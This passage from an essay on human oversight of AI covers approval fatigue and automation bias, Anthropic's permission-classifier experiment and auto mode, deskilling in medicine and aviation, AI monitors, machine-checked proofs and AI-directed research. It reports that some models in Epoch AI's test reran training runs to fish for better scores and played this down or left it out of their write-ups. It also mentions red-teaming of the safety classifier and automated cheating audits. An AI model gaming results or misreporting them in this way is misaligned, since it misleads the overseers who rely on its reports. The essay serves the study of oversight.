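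Some of this reluctance is reasonable. A checker who expects one claim in ten to be wrong, and finds one in a hundred, will start to accept doubtful claims. Klein and Feltmate report that an analysis of 30 published studies supports this explanation. Observers at first overestimate how common signals are, then report fewer to match the true number.

Suppose the insurer buys a better system, and the share of wrong settlements falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Among 10,000 claims, the number of errors falls from 100 to 50. The checker used to catch 80 percent of the errors, so 20 got through. If the checker now catches only half because errors are so rare, 25 get through, which is more than before. The average check is also worth only $2.50, less than the $3 it costs, so the insurer has a reason to stop checking. If it does, all 50 errors get through.

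These catch rates are invented, and the laboratory results do not show how far real ones would fall in an office. More errors get through only if the share of errors missed grows faster than the error rate shrinks. If the new system had cut the errors to 10, the insurer would have done better than before even with no checker.

People also catch a smaller share of signals when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. An AI agent that works quickly may therefore be harder to watch than a slow one with the same error rate.

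### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias can affect the first decision of the morning as easily as the last. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes it from anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Complacency means checking too little, as when an insurer's checker never opens the invoice because the system is usually right.

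In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias as problems of attention. People monitor a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. Programmers are in this position when they start an agent so that they can work on something else.

Much of the recent evidence comes from software development. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent's code was correct if it passed its tests, and that the agent would do what its plan said. These assumptions save time and are often right, but they fail when the tests are poor or the agent departs from the plan.

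*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of how programmers review code. In one, teams accepted AI-assisted changes faster than purely human ones, with fewer comments and reviews. That looks like complacency, though the AI-assisted changes may have been more routine. In the other, an eye-tracking study, programmers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

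The clinician in the chest X-ray exercise by Huang and colleagues also seemed to catch few of the AI's errors, but one clinician's results are not enough to establish how common such deference is among doctors.

### Too many requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users of its coding agent stop paying close attention to what they are approving after many requests. They accepted 93 percent of requests at the time, and 97 percent by August 2026. A high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless.

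Many users get rid of permission requests. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent have at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the commands that can do the most damage. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Some of these users may have decided that the risk is small. But Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, warn software designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference.

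*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 of the 105, the request was uninformative. Such requests can be hard to judge even for someone who reads them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports leave out sessions that went well, so these numbers do not measure how often approval fails.

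People who carefully check a machine's output may still pay little attention to the actions it takes along the way. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal actions such as deleting data or opening a file of passwords.

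Programmers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy users probably both hear of more incidents and face more requests, so this does not show that knowing about the danger makes people careless. But it also does not support the idea that awareness is enough to make people review closely. The answers are self-reports, and the researchers discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast.

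### The Claude Code experiment

The best recent measurement of human approval comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

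Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that judges each proposed action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published figures make it possible to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier for every command would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. On this evidence, routine human approval adds almost nothing to the classifier.

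The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue could explain this, but so could a vigilance decrement, because time and the number of requests increase together. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those with long sessions may have been less careful from the start.

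Fatigue within the session explains only part of the failure. Even early on, the testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Perhaps they had learned elsewhere to click through such requests, did not understand the commands, or did not care about files that were not theirs. A programmer with her own database at stake would probably do better than 13.6 percent. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

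Anthropic benefits from the finding because it supports a default setting that lets the company's agent run for longer without interruption. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the setting deliver about 25 percent more code changes. The experiment also did not measure false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. In the company's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic wrote then that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would have gone ahead even in the new experiment.

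Users are much more critical of an agent's whole plans than of its single actions, rejecting 39 percent of plans and only 3 percent of actions. Plans are rarer, and it is easier to have an opinion about a plan than about a line of commands. But part of the gap may have nothing to do with attention, because a user can reject a safe plan just to ask for a different design.

### Overload

Mackworth's watchers had almost nothing to do, whereas many people who oversee AI complain of having too much. Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies, and Bedard, Kropp and colleagues published the results in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Harvard Business Review, March 2026). Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that the main question was whether people had ever been mentally exhausted by "excessive use of, interaction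 with, and/or oversight of AI tools", meaning more than their minds could handle. Of those who used AI, 14 percent said yes.

Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload (Rogelberg, 2026, *'AI brain fry' is real*). Among people with "brain fry", 34 percent intended to leave their employer, compared with 25 percent of those without it. People with brain fry also reported 39 percent more major errors (The Decoder, *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*).

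These findings are all self-reported, including the errors. The survey cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue, because people in demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and be more tired. Its main question mixes oversight with ordinary use of AI, and the word "excessive" builds part of the answer into the question. BCG also advises companies on how to introduce AI, so it could gain business from employers who worry about fatigue. The Decoder adds that the strain could pass as people get used to new tools.

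Oversight alone does not easily explain the differences between occupations. According to ITPro, 26 percent of workers in marketing and 18 percent in software engineering reported brain fry, but only 6 percent did in legal departments, where much of the work is careful reading. Lawyers may use fewer AI tools, or they may already be used to checking documents.

Self-reported productivity was highest among people who used three AI tools at once and lower among those who used four or more. If attention limits people to about three tools, each person will oversee few machines and employers will need many overseers. But a tool that a worker consults all day takes far more attention than a machine that seldom needs help. Each Waymo assistant on duty can cover 43 cars because the cars do not need constant watching.

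Most programmers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said that agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding. Both can be true because an agent may take away the easy typing and leave a shorter day made up entirely of decisions.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, most of which nobody has yet tested on people who oversee AI agents. One is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the person all of it at once. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with larger decisions. In an experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe, 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at chosen points along the way rather than only at the end, but this preference does not show that they would catch more errors that way. Larger decisions also hide more, because the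 agent can later add an unwise command that was not in the plan the person approved.

Another way to reduce the number of decisions is to let people write rules in advance, such as "never spend more than $50 without asking". In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background and who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules stopped less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far at the time they happened. A rule that requires the agent to ask first only postpones the decision until a moment when the person may not be paying attention.

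### Breaks and rotation

Breaks are the best-supported remedy, at least for monitoring. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely, and in a later clock experiment 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. The short interruptions took up about a tenth of the watch. Long breaks require many more staff. If workers rested every other half-hour, a monitoring seat staffed around the clock would need more than ten full-time workers instead of just over five. Rotating people to other useful work between watches avoids most of the added labor cost.

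It is unclear how much breaks would help people who approve an agent's actions. Even if breaks had restored every tester in the Claude Code experiment to the early-session blocking rate, the testers would have blocked only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands.

### Planted errors

An employer can also slip known errors into the work and see whether the checker finds them. This makes errors less rare, gives the checker feedback and measures the share of planted errors the checker catches. In the model by Huang and colleagues, employers can reward careful checking only if they can observe it, and planted errors would let them do so.

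In the insurer's case, planting 150 faulty claims among the 10,000 would raise the share of errors from 0.5 to about 2 percent. Checking the planted claims would cost $450, at $3 each. If planting them brought the catch rate back up from 50 to 80 percent, the checker would stop 15 more real errors, which would otherwise cost $15,000.

The laboratory evidence is encouraging but indirect. People detect more when signals are common, and those who train with frequent signals do better even after signals become rare. Feedback reduced or removed the decline in detection in Mackworth's experiments. But frequent signals also produce more false alarms, which cost money when a checker holds up good work. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or the checker will learn to spot only the plants. Mitchell and colleagues add that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an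 employer could use the results to judge people's performance rather than to decide when they need a rest.

### Judging before looking

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have overseers record their own decision before seeing the machine's. This prevents the machine's answer from shaping their first judgement and leaves a record of both decisions. Overseers may still change their minds when they see that the machine's answer differs. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

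The main drawback is that a checker who settles every claim herself before looking at the AI system's answer does all the work the system was supposed to save. The insurer could instead ask her to settle one claim in 20 unaided and compare her decisions with the system's. That would take a fraction of the time, show how often she and the system disagree, and give her some practice at a skill she might otherwise lose. However, it would not stop her from deferring to the system on the other 19.

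## Loss of skill and the supply of future overseers

The insurer's checker can judge an AI system's settlements because she once settled thousands of claims herself. If AI takes over that work, people with her skill may lose it, and beginners may never learn it. Both problems are called deskilling, but they need different remedies, since experts have to stay in practice and beginners need somewhere to learn.

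### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge was writing about industrial control rooms. Her argument has four steps:

1. The operator stays for the situations that the machine cannot handle.
2. By the time the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than normal running does.
3. Skill fades without use, and the machine now does the work that used to exercise it.
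4. The better the machine, the less often the operator practises, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare emergency.

Bainbridge explains that an experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Someone who has only watched for years may be inexperienced again, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from their own corrections. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an alarm leaves no time for that.

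Bainbridge saw that the problem could get worse over time. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, which were "riding on their skills", but later operators would never have run a plant by hand.

The argument is strongest where someone must quickly take over a running process. A pilot has to keep flying, but a claims checker can set a doubtful claim aside and spend an hour on it. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Many software agents can stop safely, so their overseers may never need to react as fast as an operator, though someone still has to work out what went wrong.

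### Experts who lose a skill

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to spot growths. From then on, the tool was switched on or off according to the date of the examination. The study compared roughly three months before the change with three months after it, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with the tool available. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

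| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The last row of the table also shows that, even with the tool on, doctors found adenomas less often than before it arrived. They may have lost more skill than the tool could make up for, but a simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. As Margondai and colleagues note, critics also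 point out that the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

It would also be surprising if doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience forgot how to find adenomas in three months. Budzyń and colleagues make a similar point, though they use it to dismiss other explanations for the fall. They suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. If so, the problem is closer to inattention than to deskilling, and might be easier to reverse. In a later reply to critics, they called their work "hypothesis-generating".

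A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline in skill. It followed examinations at one centre for three years, with AI in half of the rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived kept improving in examinations without it, and the others stayed about the same. The study did not assign doctors to AI at random, but it covered 4,712 matched examinations and gave skill far more time to fade. A 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, points out that doctors in the same study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. It attributes this to the tool drawing attention to trivial growths. That would be a serious problem, but it would be an effect of using the tool rather than a lasting loss of skill.

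Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, despite rarely practising. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a navigation error. When the researchers blocked the airspeed sensors, all but one pilot followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, although nearly all of them eventually diagnosed the fault.

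Navigation errors were more common among pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flight. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But the study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it does not show how much skill these pilots had lost.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots and found that long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely by hand than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. This is good evidence for the third step of Bainbridge's argument, that unused skill fades, although long-haul pilots would get fewer landings even without automation.

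### Beginners who never acquire it

Catalini and colleagues call the second process the missing junior loop. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, and firms stop giving them that work once AI does it more cheaply. In their model, a society's stock of experience changes as follows:

change in experience = learning rate × education^γ × (routine work + fidelity × simulated practice)^(1 − γ) − experience that fades

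The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of a skill people can learn from theory. Fidelity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much an hour of simulated practice teaches compared with an hour of real work. Suppose γ is 0.5 and nobody uses simulation. If routine work falls by three quarters, people gain new experience at half the previous rate. If routine work disappears, they gain none, however much education they have. If 5 percent of experience then fades each year, half is gone in about 14 years.

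That collapse follows from Catalini and colleagues' assumption that education and practice multiply. Their formula also omits any skill gained from time spent overseeing. A junior checker who regularly finds out which AI settlements were wrong would presumably learn something about claims. The model is therefore probably too pessimistic about work where mistakes soon come to light, and more convincing where they take years to appear.

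Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use AI while learning a task may never develop the basic skills they would need to step in when it fails. Earlier tools give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. But a pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas an AI system can make that decision too.

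Catalini and colleagues' other idea, the codifier's curse, concerns people who are already experts. Whenever an expert corrects an AI system or scores its output, the firm can record the decision and use it to train a better system. In their economic model, the knowledge gained this way grows in proportion to the time experts spend overseeing. An expert who refuses to take part gains little, because another expert will accept the fee and supply much the same knowledge. Each expert therefore has a reason to take part, even though the resulting system may replace them all.

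The missing junior loop reduces the supply of skilled checkers, but the codifier's curse also reduces the need for them. If recorded decisions teach a system to handle unusual claims, the insurer may not need the experts its juniors would have become. A shortage would arise where beginners lose their routine work but experts' judgement proves hard to copy.

### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

American payroll data fit the idea of a missing junior loop. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown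 as fast as in the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the gap among the young arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left.

The pattern is strongest where people use AI to automate tasks. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that young people have lost ground in work based on written, teachable knowledge, while experienced people have gained in work that depends on knowledge acquired through practice. If AI is responsible, firms want more of this practical knowledge but are hiring fewer of the people who would need to acquire it.

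It is unclear how much of this AI caused. Fortune reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the earlier results, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Stronger reasons for doubt are that the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, that some of the divergence began before modern chatbots, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. But SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. Humlum and Vestergaard's null result for Danish workers is weak evidence against such effects, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the hours or pay of its existing staff.

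Headcounts are also an imperfect measure of lost practice. A young programmer who leaves all the coding to an agent still counts as employed, though she may learn much less than her predecessors did.

### Does checking need the skill of doing?

People can judge some work they couldn't do themselves, if its faults are easy to perceive. A restaurant critic can tell that a sauce has curdled without being able to make one, and an editor can find a chapter dull without being able to write a better one. But noticing that the author has misread a medieval charter takes a historian's training, and academic journals usually choose reviewers who do research in the field.

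People can learn to check some kinds of work without mastering the work itself, but they still need practice at checking. A junior editor learns when a senior editor reviews her corrections, and a referee starts with amateur matches. A company that wanted overseers with no background in the work would have to create similar junior posts.

People who lack the skill to do a job themselves are likely to be better at catching an AI system's false claims than its omissions. If a colonoscopy tool marks a harmless fold of tissue, the doctor can look at the mark and dismiss it, but the doctor can find an adenoma the tool missed only by searching the bowel, which is the original job. An insurance checker can easily compare a payment with an invoice, but she needs a claims handler's knowledge to notice that the customer was entitled to something the AI left out.

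In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, understanding the task mattered more for success than being a programmer. But success often meant passing tests, and a lawyer whose program passes them all could still miss a security hole that a programmer would see.

An overseer who has to take over clearly needs to be able to do the work. A pilot who can recognise a bad approach but cannot fly a good one is little use when the autopilot disconnects. But even an expert's skill may be of little help when the machine makes better decisions than the expert. Bainbridge points out that firms often install a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

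### Simulated practice

Simulation might provide practice if real work no longer does. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, failing that, training them on simulators. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

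Evidence from aviation supports practice in general more strongly than it supports simulators. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice, and cite earlier research suggesting that computer-based simulators can maintain mental skills. But the pilots in their study who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings coped with the failures no better than the rest. This is weak evidence because the study had only 16 pilots, and the researchers suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) concludes that simulator training alone is insufficient. It also reports that pilots avoid flying by hand on real flights for fear of setting off alerts in the airline's data monitoring. An insurer that used planted errors to grade its checkers might similarly discourage them from practising.

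Learning to do the work unaided before using automation may also help. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, reports that pilots who have flown small aircraft by hand often have stronger manual skills when they move to automated cockpits. However, some of them may have been keener pilots to begin with.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled "AI-off practice" for doctors and separate records of their performance with and without AI. They do not think every lost skill matters, since a doctor who spends less effort spotting growths may spend more on examining the whole bowel. The two colonoscopy studies are in effect rough tests of working without AI about half the time. Unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan, so it is still unclear whether that much practice is enough.

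Simulation should be easier to arrange for office work than for flying. The insurer could give trainees old claims to settle by hand, then show them how each one turned out. Catalini and colleagues expect AI itself to generate practice that is more efficient than traditional education or learning on the job. This seems plausible for claims and programming, where trainees can quickly find out whether a decision was right, but less so for work such as investing in start-ups, where past cases are few and the next one may be quite different.

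### Who pays for the training

Routine work used to pay for much of a beginner's training. Suppose the insurer pays a trainee $20 an hour and the claims she settles are worth $15 an hour. Over two years, or 3,400 hours, her training costs the insurer $17,000. If an AI system can settle an hour's worth of her claims for $1, her work is worth only $1 an hour, and training her costs $64,600. The insurer would also risk losing her to a rival that had paid nothing for training. Each insurer might therefore prefer to hire experienced checkers, even though the industry would eventually run out of them.

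If employers hire fewer juniors, it could be a long time before they notice a shortage of senior overseers. Suppose people stay in an occupation for 40 years and each year's intake is 19 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. After ten years, the workforce would be only about 5 percent smaller, and the number of people with more than ten years' experience would not have changed.

Overseers may not be in short supply if the work needs fewer people. In the three-step example of an AI chain, human time per job fell by 56 percent. If output did not grow, there would be more people than the work required even if 19 percent fewer entered the field. A shortage is more likely where demand for AI work grows quickly, checkers need years of practice, and experts' decisions are hard to turn into training data. Medicine seems more likely to face a shortage than routine insurance claims.

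Where such a shortage is likely, somebody would have to pay for practice that produces nothing to sell. Aviation rules already impose part of this cost by barring pilots who have been inactive for more than six months from flying by instruments. A similar rule for AI overseers would oblige employers to keep their experts in practice, but it would not give employers a reason to hire beginners. Creating that incentive would probably require a training subsidy, or a levy on all firms that hope to hire experienced overseers later.

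## Whether AI can do the overseeing itself

A levy to train human overseers would be wasted if AI could do the overseeing by the time the trainees qualified. AI has already taken over much of the work of approving actions. On 14 August 2026, Claude Code ended routine manual approval by default on several plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In this "auto mode", Anthropic's classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then usually finds a safer route or asks the user. The user resumes approving actions one by one only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

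The change probably eliminated very few jobs, because hardly anyone worked full-time approving an agent's commands. If a programmer used to get 100 requests a day and spent five seconds on each, auto mode saves her about eight minutes a day. The larger effect is that an agent can now work for hours without her. At Nuro, a self-driving company, research agents run overnight and engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. The engineers still approve the AI's work, but they make fewer decisions, each covering a longer series of the agents' actions.

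Some of the work moves to people who set rules for the classifier or test it, and a few specialists can improve the checks for every user at once. Administrators can list actions that the classifier must never allow, and Garner Health switched on auto mode for all 550 of its employees through one central setting. Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking the classifier, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. On new attacks, the strengthened version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

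Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the company's experiment with paid testers, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

### Monitoring without a watcher

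AI has an advantage in monitoring because it doesn't get bored. In *TasteVal*, a test of AI models' judgement as researchers, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) left most of the supervision to other models. One monitor read every experiment a model proposed, and another read every report of the results. After each run, an AI auditor searched the logs for cheating, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed by hand whatever it flagged. There were about 950 runs, far more than two people could have watched.

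The human role in such a system resembles that of Waymo's remote assistants, who respond when a car sends a request for help. The number of jobs then depends much more on how many alarms there are and how long each takes to resolve than on how many systems are running. But people who look only at alarms will not find the problems that the monitor misses, so somebody also has to examine a sample of the runs that raised no alarm.

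### Proofs that a small program can check

An expert normally audits a mathematical proof by reading it and looking for mistakes. In a machine-checked proof, a small program called the kernel does the checking instead. The author writes the statement and every step in a formal language such as Lean, and the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because the kernel rejects any nonsense they write and they have to try again.

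In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, and it came as 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 28 years of full-time work to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct the next day, after four checks:

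1. **The statement is the right one.** It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent programs compared the theorem in the proof with the one in Mathlib.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

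Only the first check needed a mathematician's judgement, and mathematicians had done that work before the proof existed. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore could not have worded the statement to suit his proof. The other checks mostly consisted of running programs. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof, and Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks. KIberblick adds that nobody had yet understood the proof. Mathematicians could spend years explaining it, but that work would be mathematics rather than oversight.

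The same method works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with a company called Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. For each test, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, at least on a simplified model of the computer.

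### Proving the right thing

None of these software proofs establishes that a library does its job. An image library that turned every photograph upside down could pass, as long as it never crashed. Somebody has to decide what the program should do and write a specification, a description precise enough to prove the program against. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and the assumptions behind them. Their firm sells verification services, so they have an interest in the argument, but it seems right.

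The insurer could get a proof that its software applies a certain formula to every claim. Someone would still have to turn the policy's wording into that formula, and no proof could show that a customer's invoice was genuine.

Writing specifications is skilled work, but it is unlikely to employ many people, because one specification covers every run of a program. If the world needed a million new specifications a year and each took 20 hours, about 11,800 full-time workers could write them all. An AI system could also draft the specification for a person to approve. That person would need to check it carefully, because a mistake in the specification affects every later run and the proof checker cannot detect it.

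### Directing experiments

TasteVal gives some reason to doubt that directing AI will remain work for people, although it looks like the kind of oversight least likely to be automated. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert tackled one of eight open-ended AI research problems by describing experiments to a coding agent, which ran them and reported back. AI models then took the experts' place, with the same coding agent and the same limit on computing time. One model was therefore directing another towards a goal that people had set.

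The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem, so it would typically need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. The 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. But the model's runs cost $282 on average, including computing, and the experts' cost $9,123, so an employer might choose the model even if it were somewhat worse than the expert.

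Models did have weaknesses. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the models' lack of invention isn't a reason to prefer human directors.

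The problems also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts could see the scoring method, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who couldn't.

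### When the model reports its own results

The research group Epoch AI gave models much more freedom in a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models each received 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a technique for training AI. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's test |
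|---|---|---|
| What the model decided | Which experiments to run and what to conclude | Everything from the first idea to the write-up |
| How researchers judged the result | A score on hidden test data | By checking the model's submission and claims |
| Best result | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency | 15 percent of the human technique's gain |

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the 15 percent improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to carefully check all the research such a model produces.

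This is good evidence that letting AI direct a project can create auditing work for people, but it comes from a single research problem. Two newer models have since done better on the same problem, probably because they had seen the human technique in training, but they still did not fully match it.

The results of the two tests are compatible. In TasteVal, the final score came from data that the models never saw, so lucky results on the visible data helped less. An employer with a measure like that can leave many decisions to a model. Creating the measure takes human work, but not much per use. Each TasteVal problem took about 30 hours to design and build and was used for about 120 model runs, or 15 minutes of preparation per run, not counting the experts' own attempts.

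People still seem to be better at choosing what to work on. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models produced better study designs than a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. When Anthropic tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and another human researcher was estimated to agree 77 percent of the time. Even if people keep this advantage, the work may not occupy many of them, because choosing a question takes far less time than answering it.

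### Errors that two models share

A common argument for keeping people as checkers is that two AI systems may make the same mistakes. Suppose the insurer's AI system settles 100 of 10,000 claims wrongly, and a second model rechecks every claim and catches 80 of the errors. If a person then checked every claim and caught 80 percent of the remaining 20 errors, she would save the insurer $16,000, at $1,000 an error. Her work would cost $30,000, so the insurer would lose $14,000 by hiring her.

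Now suppose both models share a blind spot that contains half of the errors. The second model catches only 40 of the 100, leaving 60. The same human check now saves $48,000, so it is worth its cost. If blind spots this large were common and lasting, they would support many jobs.

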